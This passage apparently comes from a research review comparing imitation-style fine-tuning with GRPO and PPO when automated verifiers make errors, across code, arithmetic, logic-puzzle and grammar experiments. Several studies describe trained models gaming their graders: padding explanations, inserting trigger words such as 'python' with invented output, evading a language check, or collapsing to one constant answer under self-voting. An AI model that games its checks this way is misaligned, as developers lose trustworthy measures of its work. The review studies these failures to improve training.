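A model can also grade its own answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each mathematics problem 32 times and treated its most common answer as correct. They then trained the model with a policy-gradient method, giving each response a reward of 1 if it matched that answer and 0 otherwise. This works at first because the majority answer is right more often than a single attempt. Early in training, the model improved about as fast as one trained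 on the real answers.

On a large set of competition problems, accuracy on separate tests peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem, which earns full reward because the 32 answers always agree. A weak KL penalty did not prevent the collapse.

Shafayat and colleagues then changed only the source of the labels, running policy-gradient training against a stored list of the original model's majority answers. Training stayed stable and reached similar accuracy. With fixed labels, giving the same answer to every problem earns little reward, because it matches the stored label on only a few problems. The policy gradient alone was therefore not enough to cause the collapse, which also required a grader that changed along with the policy.

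The finding also matters for imitation. A single round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning on majority answers uses fixed labels, but expert iteration that takes a new majority vote each round could in principle drift in the same way, though more slowly if there are few rounds. The drawback of fixed labels is that any problem the original majority got wrong stays mislabeled throughout training.

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, studied a slower loop of this kind. They used logic puzzles in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth. One model wrote several solutions to each puzzle and then judged each solution repeatedly. They kept the solutions on which its verdicts mostly agreed, paired accepted solutions with rejected ones, and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. In later rounds, the updated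 model both wrote and judged the solutions. For comparison, they also ran rounds in which they used the real answers to determine which solutions were correct.

| Training of Gemma 3 4B | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| One self-graded round | 40.7% |
| Two self-graded rounds | 43.3% |
| Three self-graded rounds | 44.1% |
| One round with real answers | 46.6% |
| One self-graded round, then one with real answers | 53.2% |
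| Two self-graded rounds, then one with real answers | 52.6% |

The self-graded rows show the best of several agreement thresholds, so they slightly overstate the results. In the third round, the other thresholds gave between 40.4% and 42.6%, all below the best result after two rounds, so progress had more or less stopped. The model could still learn from these puzzles, since a round with real answers added about 10 percentage points. Judging each solution many times could remove the model's random mistakes but not its systematic ones.

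The gap depended on the model's size and how it used its own feedback. A 12-billion-parameter model that revised its solutions after criticizing them reached 52.8%, almost as high as the 53.6% it reached with real answers. A 1-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing from grading itself. On broader mathematics problems, where many training questions had no easily checked answer, the 4-billion-parameter model's gains shrank to between zero and about 3 points.

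The puzzle loop levelled off rather than collapsing as majority voting had, even though its grader also changed from round to round. The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute this to the training method. Qi and colleagues ran three rounds on fixed batches, while Shafayat and colleagues updated both the policy and the labels hundreds of times. DPO also learns from rejected solutions, so the result is evidence about conservative offline training more than about imitation itself.

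## Experiments that set the verifier's error rates

Researchers can control a verifier's mistakes when it is a program that checks code or arithmetic, but not when it is a learned grader. They can loosen the program's check or reverse a known share of its verdicts while keeping the model, the prompts and the amount of training data the same. Zhou and colleagues did this in detail for rejection-sampling fine-tuning and then repeated one comparison with GRPO.

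### Strict and lenient launch checks

In the game-writing experiment, the model is given a one-paragraph description of a game and must write a complete project for Godot, an open-source game engine. Zhou and colleagues started with Qwen3-14B fine-tuned on 111 reference projects. They sampled new projects in ten families of game and tested the model on 25 tasks from four other families. The first round added 67 projects the model had written to the reference projects. Three control runs also added 67 projects from other sources.

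| Training data | Held-out projects that launch cleanly |
|---|---|
| Reference projects only | 8.8% |
| One round, strict check | 13.6% |
| Two rounds, strict check | 30.9% |
| Three rounds, strict check | 42.2% |
| Control: one round, lenient check | 8.6% |
| Control: 67 duplicated reference projects | 5.6% |
| Control: 67 strictly checked projects from a later model | 22.4% |

The lenient check erased the first-round gain. Of the 67 projects it supplied, 54 failed the strict check. The number of projects mattered much less than their quality. The launch rate still rose to 11.3% with only 8 strictly checked projects instead of 67.

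The strict check is imperfect too, because a project can launch cleanly but not be the game described. A separate judge, not used in training, checked whether each project's code matched its description. The number of projects per 100 that both launched and matched rose from 5.0 before self-training to 7.4, 12.4 and 14.4 after the three rounds, so the model did get better at the intended task. But launches rose faster, so the share of launching projects that matched their descriptions fell from 57% to 54%, 40% and 34% (calculated from the per-100 counts).

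By this measure, the error share grew from 43% to 66% over three rounds of expert iteration. The judge passed only 19 of the 25 reference projects, so it may overstate the errors, but being equally strict in every round would not explain the growth. The share may have grown because later rounds reached harder tasks. Samples covered 48 of the 111 training tasks in the first round and 101 in the third.

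### How the gain depends on precision

Zhou and colleagues ran a finer test on introductory problems from APPS, a collection of programming exercises with hidden unit tests. They lightly fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model, which then solved 20.4% of 470 held-out problems on the first attempt. They sampled eight programs for each of 1,500 training problems and built three training sets of 1,300 programs each.

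Fine-tuning on programs that passed every test raised accuracy to 25.5%. Fine-tuning on incorrect programs that passed at least half of the tests still raised it to 22.5%. Programs that had valid syntax but failed at least one test left accuracy at 20.3% and reduced the share of problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts from 41.5% to 38.3%.

A second set of runs varied only precision by replacing some of the correct programs with wrong ones, keeping the problems and the number of programs the same. Each gain below is an average over 23 training runs.

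| Share of training programs that are correct | Gain in accuracy, points | Gain if proportional to precision |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.39 | 7.39 |
| 87.5% | 6.32 | 6.47 |
| 75% | 5.37 | 5.54 |
| 50% | 3.59 | 3.70 |
| 25% | 1.89 | 1.85 |

The gain is almost exactly proportional to precision. In theory, a policy that copied its data exactly would be as accurate as the data, which also gives a straight line but a far steeper one. Raising precision from 25% to 100% would add 75 points on the training prompts, whereas it added 5.5 points on new problems. The model learned something general from correct programs, and wrong programs diluted this learning. Even data that were three quarters wrong did not push accuracy below its starting level.

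The proportional rule cannot hold for every kind of wrong program. It predicts no gain from training on data with no correct programs, but training on programs that passed half of the tests did produce a gain. Those programs probably contained much useful code, which suggests that the damage from accepting a wrong program depends on how wrong the program is.

The wrong programs were also the model's ordinary mistakes, placed on problems it could already solve. The errors a real verifier accepts cluster on hard problems, and many may share one trick. The experiment measures the effect of diluting the training data with assorted mistakes, but it does not test whether a model would learn a shared trick from a few examples.

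Even the programs labeled "correct" had only passed the APPS tests. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi et al., 2025) reports that 60% of the programs that pass those tests are wrong. The figure may be lower for the introductory problems used here, but the true precision of the cleanest training set was probably below 100%.

### Accepted errors and false negatives in imitation

To compare false positives with false negatives, Zhou and colleagues sampled 48 programs per problem and built training sets of 944 programs, with the same number for each problem. In one set, a quarter of the programs were wrong. For the others, they withheld a quarter, half or three quarters of the correct programs and filled each set from the remaining correct programs.

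| Change to the verifier's verdicts | Effect on accuracy, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted errors fill a quarter of the training set | −1.58 | −2.23 to −0.95 |
| Hides three quarters of correct programs | −0.03 | −0.74 to +0.63 |
| Half as many errors of the first kind, plus some false negatives | −0.87 | −1.56 to −0.18 |

The false negatives did no measurable harm, and the mixed case did about as much harm as its false positives would have done alone. Correct programs for the same problem are largely interchangeable, so a training set loses little when the verifier rejects some of them.

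Accepted errors also take places that correct programs could have filled, so the harm might come from the missing correct programs. To separate this effect from that of the errors themselves, Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment, keeping the same 708 correct programs and varying what was added to them. Accuracy was 2.17 points below that of the clean set with 236 wrong programs added, 0.91 points below with nothing added, and 0.40 points above with 236 duplicates of the correct programs. The last two differences are too small to distinguish from zero. Deleting the wrong programs therefore recovered more than half of the loss, even though the model then trained on less data for fewer steps.

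The finding about false negatives depends on having enough correct samples. Suppose the policy solves a problem 5% of the time. With 48 draws, the chance of having no correct program to train on is 9%. If the verifier rejects three quarters of correct programs at random, that chance rises to 55%, and the problem usually drops out of the training set. The experiment excluded this effect by giving every problem the same number of programs in each set. A developer whose strict verifier rejects much correct work may therefore still have to draw more samples or lose the hardest problems.

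Extra sampling helped only with the strict check. Raising the number of draws from 8 to 32 while keeping 900 training programs added 1.62 points when the programs had to pass every test. When they had to pass at least half the tests but not all, it added 0.31 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Eight draws with the strict check beat 32 with the partial one by 1.78 points. The partial check supplied no fully correct programs, so the two checks differ too much to show how precise a check must be for a larger sampling budget to be worthwhile.

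### The same errors under GRPO

GRPO trains on rejected responses as well as accepted ones, so a false negative does more than remove an example. Zhou and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO for 300 steps on 50 problems, using groups of eight responses. One version of the verifier accepted a quarter of wrong programs, and another rejected a quarter of correct ones. The table gives averages over eight training runs and, for the true score, the standard deviation between runs.

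| | Clean verifier | Accepted errors | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups in which every response gets the same reward | 48.8% | 36.7% | 14.1% |
| Average size of the gradient | 0.293 | 0.318 | 0.405 |
| True score of the model's own samples | 0.696 ± 0.036 | 0.629 ± 0.049 | 0.608 ± 0.028 |

The first row explains much of the difference. With a clean verifier, GRPO makes no update from a group of eight correct responses. If the verifier rejects each correct response with a probability of 25%, all eight pass only 10% of the time, so most of these groups produce an update when they should not.

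Suppose all eight responses in a group are correct, but the verifier rejects two. GRPO gives the six accepted responses a weight of about +0.58 each and the two rejected ones about −1.73 each, whereas RFT gives the six a weight of 1 and ignores the other two. The GRPO update is large, even though it contains no information about correctness. The opposite error, accepting a wrong response, cannot occur in an all-correct group. It disturbs groups in which every response is wrong, which seem to have been much less common in this experiment.

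If the rejections are random, every response in an all-correct group has the same chance of receiving the negative weight. Each response's weight therefore averages to zero, and the false negatives only add noise to training. But a verifier that always rejects one style of correct answer trains the policy away from that style.

There is good evidence that false negatives do harm under GRPO and almost none under count-matched imitation. Zhou and colleagues also conclude that switching to GRPO reverses the order of harm, making false negatives worse than accepted errors, but their data don't establish which is worse. Both kinds of error clearly lowered the true score compared with the clean verifier. The gap between the two corrupted versions was only 0.021, about one standard error given the variation between runs. On held-out problems, the false-negative version scored 1.9 points lower, with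 a 95% interval from 5.1 points lower to 1.0 higher.

The comparison is also limited to problems on which the model's starting pass rate was between 25% and 75%. Accepted errors might do more harm on harder problems, where the same verifier would be less precise.

### Training with better and worse test suites

Artificial errors may not resemble those of real unit tests. He et al. built HardTests, a more demanding set of tests for programming-competition problems. A language model wrote some test inputs directly. It also wrote programs to generate others, some large and some designed to break plausible but flawed solutions. Human-written solutions supplied the expected outputs.

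The HardTests paper compares its tests with those in TACO, an existing dataset, on programs written by a 7-billion-parameter model. Precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct, averaged 79% with HardTests and 61% with TACO. On the hardest problems, it was 56% with HardTests and 18% with TACO. HardTests also accepted 92% of the correct programs, compared with 79% for TACO.

The same tests were more precise on programs by a stronger model. For GPT-4o, the TACO tests had a precision of 88%.

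He et al. then used both test suites to train Qwen3-4B with GRPO on the same set of about 5,000 problems. For rejection sampling, they used only HardTests and compared training on programs that passed, programs that failed, and a random mixture, with one program for each of 4,989 problems.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Solved on first attempt | Solved within 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 56.2% |
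| GRPO, TACO tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| GRPO, HardTests | 39.4% | 64.8% |
| Imitation of passing programs | 36.0% | 60.0% |
| Imitation of random programs | 32.8% | 57.1% |
| Imitation of failing programs | 34.0% | 54.9% |

Better tests helped GRPO, most clearly when the model had ten attempts. Imitating passing programs worked better than imitating the other two kinds, but all three lowered first-attempt accuracy. The test set had only 105 problems, so each problem is worth about one percentage point and the smaller differences mean little.

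The paper presents both methods as evidence that test quality matters. However, it includes no rejection-sampling run with the TACO tests, so it can't show whether a weak test suite hurts imitation or GRPO more.

### Random noise in policy-gradient training

Most other studies of verifier error used only policy gradients and reversed verdicts at random. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 short Python problems. In their main experiment, each time a problem came up, they reversed all the test results for its group of responses with probability $p$.

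The trained model's score, averaged over two late evaluations, was within 1 point of the noise-free score with up to 20% noise and about 2 points below it with 30%. With 40% noise, the best score in each run averaged 8 points lower than without noise. The 15% tolerance that Zhou and colleagues cite comes from the paper's first version, and the revised version does not claim a general threshold. The revised version's 95% interval for the difference between the scores with 20% noise and without noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

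This kind of noise is unusually mild for GRPO. Reversing every reward in a group reverses every advantage, so the expected update is

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A.$$

At 20% noise, the average update keeps its direction but shrinks to 60% of its size. For RFT, the same reversals would matter more on hard prompts. If verdicts are pass-or-fail and the model succeeds on 10% of attempts, reversing 20% of the verdicts would leave only 31% of the accepted responses correct.

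In the same experiments, noise did more harm when it flipped smaller units. With 10% noise, Qwen3 8B's best score averaged 0.891 when whole groups were flipped, 0.864 when single responses were and 0.854 when single test results were, compared with 0.900 without noise. Some of these averages come from only two runs.

Plesner and colleagues also tried to vary accepted errors and false negatives separately, but they explain in their revised paper why this design cannot compare the two. A false-negative event makes every response in the group fail, and an accepted-error event makes every response pass. Neither group gives GRPO a learning signal, so swapping the two rates leaves the signal unchanged, apart from the effect of a penalty for badly formatted answers.

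Rad and colleagues reversed verdicts for individual responses, which does allow a comparison. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems. It solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training and 20.8% after training with a clean verifier. Two of their noisy verifiers made opposite kinds of error but had the same value of $t - f$, which determines the direction of GRPO training in their theory. The last column below gives the precision each verifier would have in a first round of RFT if the training problems were as hard as the validation problems and the developer kept every accepted response.

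| Verifier | $t - f$ | Accuracy after GRPO | First-round precision under RFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects 70% of correct programs | 0.3 | 16.0% | 100% |
| Accepts 70% of wrong programs | 0.3 | 14.6% | 17% |

The two verifiers were fairly similar for GRPO, but in a single round of imitation one would supply only correct programs and the other would supply mostly wrong ones. A developer who judges a verifier by $t - f$ could therefore badly misjudge its value for RFT, where the ratio $t/f$ matters.

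False negatives did less harm than accepted errors in this experiment, whereas Zhou and colleagues reported the opposite for GRPO. Rad and colleagues' own model implies that false negatives slow the final stage of training more than accepted errors do, but training lasted only two passes over the data and may have ended well before that stage. Like Zhou and colleagues, Mitsuhashi and colleagues found random false negatives more damaging than random accepted errors, in their case on grade-school mathematics, according to *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026). Which error does more harm probably depends on how often the policy is right, since false negatives can affect only correct responses and accepted errors only wrong ones.

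If a developer knows the error rates, adjusting the rewards might undo random noise. One common adjustment replaces each reward $r$ with

$$\frac{r-f}{t-f},$$

which averages 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones. When $t - f$ is small, the division magnifies the noise. The adjustment also does nothing in GRPO if both rates are the same for every response and $t$ exceeds $f$, because standardizing the rewards within a group cancels any constant shift and scaling. This agrees with how Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, describe the work of Cai and colleagues (2025). Cai and colleagues found that random errors did more harm than other studies had reported, and recovered the loss with a correction that amounts to changing the learning rate.

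*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, describes another correction that needs only the false-negative rate. Developers can estimate that rate by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a small second verifier. This correction raised a model's score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the false negatives depended on the answer's format. It failed when the wrong labels followed the model's own errors, even when researchers supplied the true noise rates. Researchers have not tested either correction on accepted errors that the policy can exploit.

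### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Random errors average out over many gradings, as explained in the theory of repeated rounds, but a policy can learn to trigger systematic ones. Egashira and colleagues compared the two kinds on sums of decimal numbers, where they could calculate every correct answer. They trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, using a variant of GRPO. Both solved about 20% of the sums at first and about 90% after training with an error-free verifier.

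| Error added to the verifier | Result |
|---|---|
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | delay |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | delay |
| Rejects correct answers containing a common formatting mark | delay |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | longer delay |
| Accepts answers close to the right number | plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | plateau |
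| Accepts any response containing "python" | collapse |

A delay means that accuracy rose more slowly but ended close to the clean result. Systematic false negatives caused only delays because the models learned to avoid them. When the verifier rejected English, one model switched to Chinese. The other added repetitive English words that confused the language detector, so the verifier accepted its correct answers. But if a verifier rejected every correct answer in some subject, the policy would have nothing to switch to and could not improve there.

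Errors that the verifier accepted systematically had lasting effects. When it accepted approximate answers, nearly every response passed by about step 50, and training stalled because all the rewards were equal. When it rewarded a trigger word, the effect depended on the behavior that came with the word. Models that learned to begin with "Certainly" then did mostly correct arithmetic. Models rewarded for "python" wrote code-like text and made up its output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

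To predict the difference, Egashira and colleagues compared the true verifier's scores for responses containing a given trigger with its scores for other responses to the same prompt. They repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. Training collapsed when a common phrase accompanied wrong answers and plateaued when it accompanied right ones. Rarer phrases that accompanied wrong answers often became rarer still and did no harm, even though the verifier always accepted them. So policy-gradient training does not reinforce every available exploit, and how often the starting policy uses an exploit matters here as well as in selection.

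The verifier's overall error rate did not predict how well training worked. A verifier that accepted approximate answers on only one side of the correct number initially accepted fewer wrong answers than one that accepted them on both sides. But it led to worse training results, especially in the larger model, probably because it taught the policy to guess consistently too high or too low.

Egashira and colleagues did not test imitation. If correct responses were initially twice as common as wrong ones containing the trigger, exact imitation would stop at two thirds correct, as in the earlier example with two accepted responses, instead of collapsing. This assumes that the model reproduces its data without generalizing, but in the "python" runs, a network learned a whole style of response from a reward for one word.

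Using the true verifier once every ten steps turned a plateau into little more than a delay, but preventing collapse required using it every second step. In most cases the policy kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct work. The flawed verifier then accepted everything, so the training signal came only from the true verifier.

A judge model can produce the same kind of failure without planted errors. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871, compared with 0.900 with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its best score was 0.704, which then fell to 0.652 while the scores the judge gave rose. Both judges recognized over 90% of correct results, but the smaller one had lower precision. These were single runs, so they don't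 isolate precision as the cause.

Retraining the judge on known exploits partly protects it. In *Checking the Checkers*, this cut the average number of accepted errors during GRPO from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without it. A new search still found tokens that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

### Auditing a verifier before training

Arunkumar and colleagues propose an alternative to overall error rate for comparing verifiers before using them. They write pairs of test responses with different true rewards and measure how often the verifier gives the worse response the higher score, counting ties as half. This measure, which they call selection error, is 0 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for ranking no better than chance.

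The experiment concerns explanations of access decisions. A small program allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the tool requested and the user's role. The features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a computer to find every minimal set of features that determines a decision. A model explains a decision by citing features, and the true reward is high when the model cites those that matter and leaves out the rest.

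One flawed verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so it did not penalize irrelevant ones. For example, if three features settle a decision, an explanation that cites two of them has a true score of 0.80, and one that cites all three plus five irrelevant features has a true score of 0.55. The flawed verifier scores the second explanation higher. Its selection error over all the test pairs was 0.21. A verifier that checked only whether the model stated the right decision had a selection error of 0.50.

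Arunkumar and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with each verifier, using a policy-gradient method that compares responses within a group. Before training, the model's true reward was 0.731.

| Verifier used in training | Selection error | True reward afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Checks only that the features are enough | 0.21 | 0.667 and 0.639 |
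| Checks only that no needed feature is missing | 0.13 | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature with 15% probability | 0.14 | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.50 | 0.714 |

In the first run with the "enough features" verifier, true reward fell to 0.667 while the verifier's score reached 0.940. The number of features cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5, and in a second run from 5.1 to 8.6, so the model had learned to pad its responses. The decision-only verifier did less harm despite its higher selection error, because almost every response stated the right decision. All the rewards in a group were therefore usually equal, and 137 of the 150 steps gave the model no training signal.

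Random misreading did about as much damage as the padding exploit, though the long-run theory of random error might suggest it would do less. With ten features, a 15% error rate per feature corrupts about 80% of explanations, and 150 steps give the errors little time to average out. The same reported noise rate can therefore have very different effects in different tasks.

Arunkumar and colleagues predicted the damage by multiplying selection error by the share of training steps in which rewards differed within a group. In their first set of runs, this product accounted for about 92% of the variation in damage when they fitted separate slopes for verifiers that scored too high and those that scored too low. At the same value of the product, verifiers that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low.

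They repeated the experiment in different software with two models and several settings. The "enough features" verifier again reduced true reward relative to exact training in all ten runs, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. The models also cited more features again. Verifiers that scored too high still did more damage than those that scored too low, though the size of the difference was very uncertain.

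The amount of damage did not replicate, averaging 0.218 in the original runs and between 0.017 and 0.096 in the new ones. Changing the number of trainable weights, the numerical precision or the amount of initial training did not explain the gap. Selection error may help a developer choose between verifiers, but the fitted formula cannot predict how much damage a flawed one will do. It is also untested for imitation, although a filter that keeps the highest-scoring explanations would favour the padded ones too.

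## Direct comparisons on the same prompts and the same verifier

Most of the experiments described so far used only one of the two methods. A few studies trained the same starting model both ways, with the same prompts and verifier. In the one study where every step of the model's work could be checked, imitation produced more of the errors that the verifier misses.

### A grammar with checkable steps

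Abdulsalam and colleagues invented a language of 20 letters. Each letter has one to three possible expansions, each a string of two to six letters. No two letters share an expansion, so each expansion contracts back to exactly one letter. For example, *a* expands to *qs*, *q* can expand to *nd*, and *s* can expand to *iq*. Applying these three rules turns *a* into *ndiq*.

The model has to undo such an expansion. It receives the long string and the target letter, then writes one rewriting step per line until it reaches the target. Its limit is 256 tokens, which is enough to apply one rule at a time at the lowest difficulty level. Each higher level needs one more step, so the model must usually find shortcuts. A program that knows the grammar can sort every step into one of four types.

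| Type of step | Example | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive: applies one rule | *nd* becomes *q* | yes |
| Macro: combines successive rules | *qiq* becomes *a* | yes |
| Parallel: applies separate rules at once | *ndiq* becomes *qs* | yes |
| Spurious: follows from no rules | *ndi* becomes *a* | no |

The reward does not depend on these types. A response earns 1 if its lines have the right format, each line begins with the string that ended the previous one, and the last string is the target, and 0 otherwise. The verifier therefore accepts responses with spurious steps if they meet these conditions, much as an answer matcher accepts bad reasoning that ends in the right number.

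Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch on random chains of primitive steps, then trained it further with either GRPO or RFT. Both methods used the same prompts, batch size and optimizer, with four responses per prompt and a very weak KL penalty. RFT drew fresh samples from the current policy, discarded the failures and fine-tuned the model on the rest.

RFT improved faster at first but then levelled off, while GRPO kept improving and finished ahead, with its largest lead on the hardest problems. The measure was the share of held-out problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts. Before this training, the model had solved only 17.5% of the problems with 1,024 attempts at each, and none at the two highest levels.

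The two methods also differed in the kind of shortcut they learned. Under GRPO, macros began to spread after about 5,000 iterations and outnumbered primitive steps by about iteration 12,500, while spurious shortcuts stayed rare. RFT also found some valid shortcuts, but it produced many more spurious ones, which remained a large share of its shortcuts throughout training.

RFT produced more spurious steps than GRPO, which is evidence against the claim that imitation exploits a verifier's flaws less than RL does. Weaker optimization cannot explain why GRPO produced fewer, because GRPO also reached the higher success rate.

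Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute the difference to failed responses, which only GRPO uses. But for small steps on fresh samples, the two updates agree on average on any one prompt, so random variation may matter, since each group had only four responses. The weighting of prompts may also matter, because GRPO stops learning from problems it always solves, while RFT keeps imitating solutions to them, and the easiest problems made up 60% of the training mixture. The experiment does not separate these possible causes.

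It also tests only flaws that sometimes cause failure. A spurious step can leave a string that no longer leads to the target, but a trick that always passes would give GRPO no failures to learn from.

The model had about 38 million parameters, calculated from its dimensions, and its training data contained only rewriting chains, with no text about graders, unit tests or ways to cheat them. A large pretrained model may have already learned such tricks. The grammar experiment therefore provides much weaker evidence about strategies aimed at the grader than about careless work that happens to pass.

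The audit also accepts any single jump from the whole prompt to the target, even if the model only copied the target letter. Such a jump is valid by definition because the prompt is made by expanding the target. But most of the macros the model used at the end of GRPO training had already appeared at earlier checkpoints. Whole-prompt jumps would rarely repeat like this, which suggests that the model had learned reusable rules.

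A follow-up experiment trained Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model about a hundred times larger, to simplify Boolean circuits. GRPO solved 57 of 160 held-out circuits that were too long for a one-gate-at-a-time solution, and every solution with the right final form contained only valid steps. Abdulsalam and colleagues did not run RFT on this task, so it is unknown whether imitation would have produced more invalid steps in a pretrained model.

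### What imitation costs when the check is exact

Chaudhry compared GRPO with RFT on arithmetic puzzles. In one puzzle, the model has to take the integers from 3 to 51, keep the multiples of 8, square them, reverse the digits of each square and find the median, which is 652. The verifier compares the model's final integer with the computed answer.

Chaudhry tried 27 combinations of settings and training data for RFT to avoid an unfair comparison, but used a single published recipe for GRPO. RFT sampled 192 solutions per problem from the base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and trained on the correct ones for several passes. GRPO sampled from the current model at each of 300 steps. The table gives accuracy on 300 test problems, averaged over three training runs. The base model scored 67.3%.

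| Training problems | RFT | GRPO | GRPO's lead, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 | 4.8 to 12.1 |
| 100 of mixed difficulty | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 | 4.8 to 13.7 |
| 73 that the base model sometimes solved | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 | 6.7 to 15.1 |

The third set contains only problems that the base model solved between one and seven times in eight attempts. These problems are the most likely to give GRPO a learning signal at the start, and Chaudhry predicted that restricting RFT to them would recover most of GRPO's advantage. Instead, RFT scored 2.7 points lower than when it was trained on the full mixed set.

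Three rounds of RFT, each sampling from the latest model, helped more. They reached 70.1% on the third set, recovering 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap, or about 30%. The gain is uncertain, because evaluating the same model on a different machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points. The remaining 7.7 points reflect several differences at once, since GRPO learned from failures, refreshed its samples a hundred times as often, used a higher learning rate and drew more samples.

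GRPO's responses were longer and hit the token limit more often, and truncated responses counted as failures. Even if every truncated RFT response had been right and every truncated GRPO response wrong, GRPO would still have led by at least 6 points on each set.

Because the answer check is exact, these figures measure how much worse imitation performs than GRPO, but not how much either method exploits a flawed verifier. On the hardest third of the test, the base model scored 29%, the single-round RFT models between 23% and 30%, and the GRPO models between 41% and 58%. The GRPO models' higher scores on these problems suggest that GRPO might be more exposed to a flawed verifier there, since accepted errors are also most common on hard problems.

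Chaudhry tested one deliberately flawed reward, but only with GRPO. It accepted any complete response that stated a final answer, right or wrong. In a single run, accuracy with greedy decoding fell from 67.3% to 63.7%, but accuracy on random samples rose from 42.5% to 60.3%, higher than any single-round RFT model trained on correct solutions. Learning to finish with a clear answer could therefore account for RFT's gains on random samples. An RFT run with the same flawed reward would have directly tested whether it harms RFT less than GRPO.

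### Earlier evidence on reasoning errors and performance

The concern that imitation preserves bad reasoning predates GRPO. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems. They measured how often its final answers were wrong, and human annotators looked for mistaken steps in solutions whose final answers were right. The annotations give the fraction of solutions accepted by an answer-matching verifier that contain flawed reasoning.

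| Training | Wrong final answers | Error share |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human-written solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| The same, followed by expert iteration | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Expert iteration from a model prompted with five examples | 23.5% | 19.8% |

The first and third models got nearly the same share of answers right, but the third reached them by faulty reasoning more often. One of its solutions correctly finds that a character uses 12 face masks in two days, but includes the statement that there are two days in a day. The rate of faulty reasoning was 5% for the first model and 8% for the third when both annotators had to report a mistake, and 18% and 32% when one was enough. The annotations are noisy, and the two models' ranges overlap.

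Uesato and colleagues reduced the error share with a more demanding filter for expert iteration. They selected solutions using a reward model trained to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be correct. When a reward model also chose the final output, the error share was 5.5%, compared with 12.4% for expert iteration filtered by answers alone. The reward model was trained only on final-answer labels, but its predictions agreed better with human judgments of the steps than with those labels.

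Uesato and colleagues used expert iteration for all their reinforcement learning, so they did not test whether a policy gradient would have done better. They also did not measure the prompted model's error share before training, so expert iteration may have made faulty reasoning more common or only preserved what was already there.

Two later studies compared performance directly. Havrilla and colleagues trained Llama-2 models with expert iteration and with PPO on two sets of school math problems, GSM8K and SVAMP. The PPO figures are for its best variant.

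| Problems and starting point | Model size | Expert iteration | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, after supervised training | 7 billion | 48% | 46% |
| GSM8K, after supervised training | 13 billion | 53% | 51% |
| GSM8K, pretrained model | 7 billion | 31% | 32% |
| GSM8K, pretrained model | 13 billion | 40% | 41% |
| SVAMP, pretrained model | 7 billion | 58% | 44% |
| SVAMP, pretrained model | 13 billion | 69% | 52% |

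Expert iteration matched or beat PPO overall. After supervised training, expert iteration used about ten times as many samples as PPO, but both methods took about a day.

Havrilla and colleagues stress that their reward was based on the true answer. They suggest that with unreliable reward models, PPO limits overoptimization better than expert iteration, because clipping and the KL penalty restrain the policy and expert iteration has no such protection built in. This is reasonable, but their experiments don't test it. Their expert iteration also restarted from the pretrained model each round, which restrains drift in a different way. They cite three studies of training on human preferences in which, they say, PPO did better. But in one of these, the ReST translation study, ReST scored higher than PPO on the reward model and avoided PPO's loss of overlap with human translations.

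Xiong and colleagues found a small gap between imitation and GRPO on harder mathematics. They compared RAFT, which imitates accepted responses, with a variant of it called RAFT++ and two policy-gradient methods. The scores are averages over three benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
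| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ weights each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one and clips that ratio, as GRPO does. This makes it nearly a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for accepted responses, 0 for the rest and no baseline. Its near tie with GRPO therefore shows that a model can learn well without failed samples, but is weaker evidence about ordinary supervised imitation, which trailed GRPO by 2.5 to 4 points.

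### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from sampling. In every iteration, Xiong and colleagues drew new responses to 1,024 problems from a collection of about 860,000. Chaudhry's RFT sampled once from the base model and made several passes over solutions to at most 100 problems. Chaudhry notes this difference and does not claim to contradict the earlier result. Fresh samples are not always enough, though, since RFT also had them in the grammar experiment and still fell behind.

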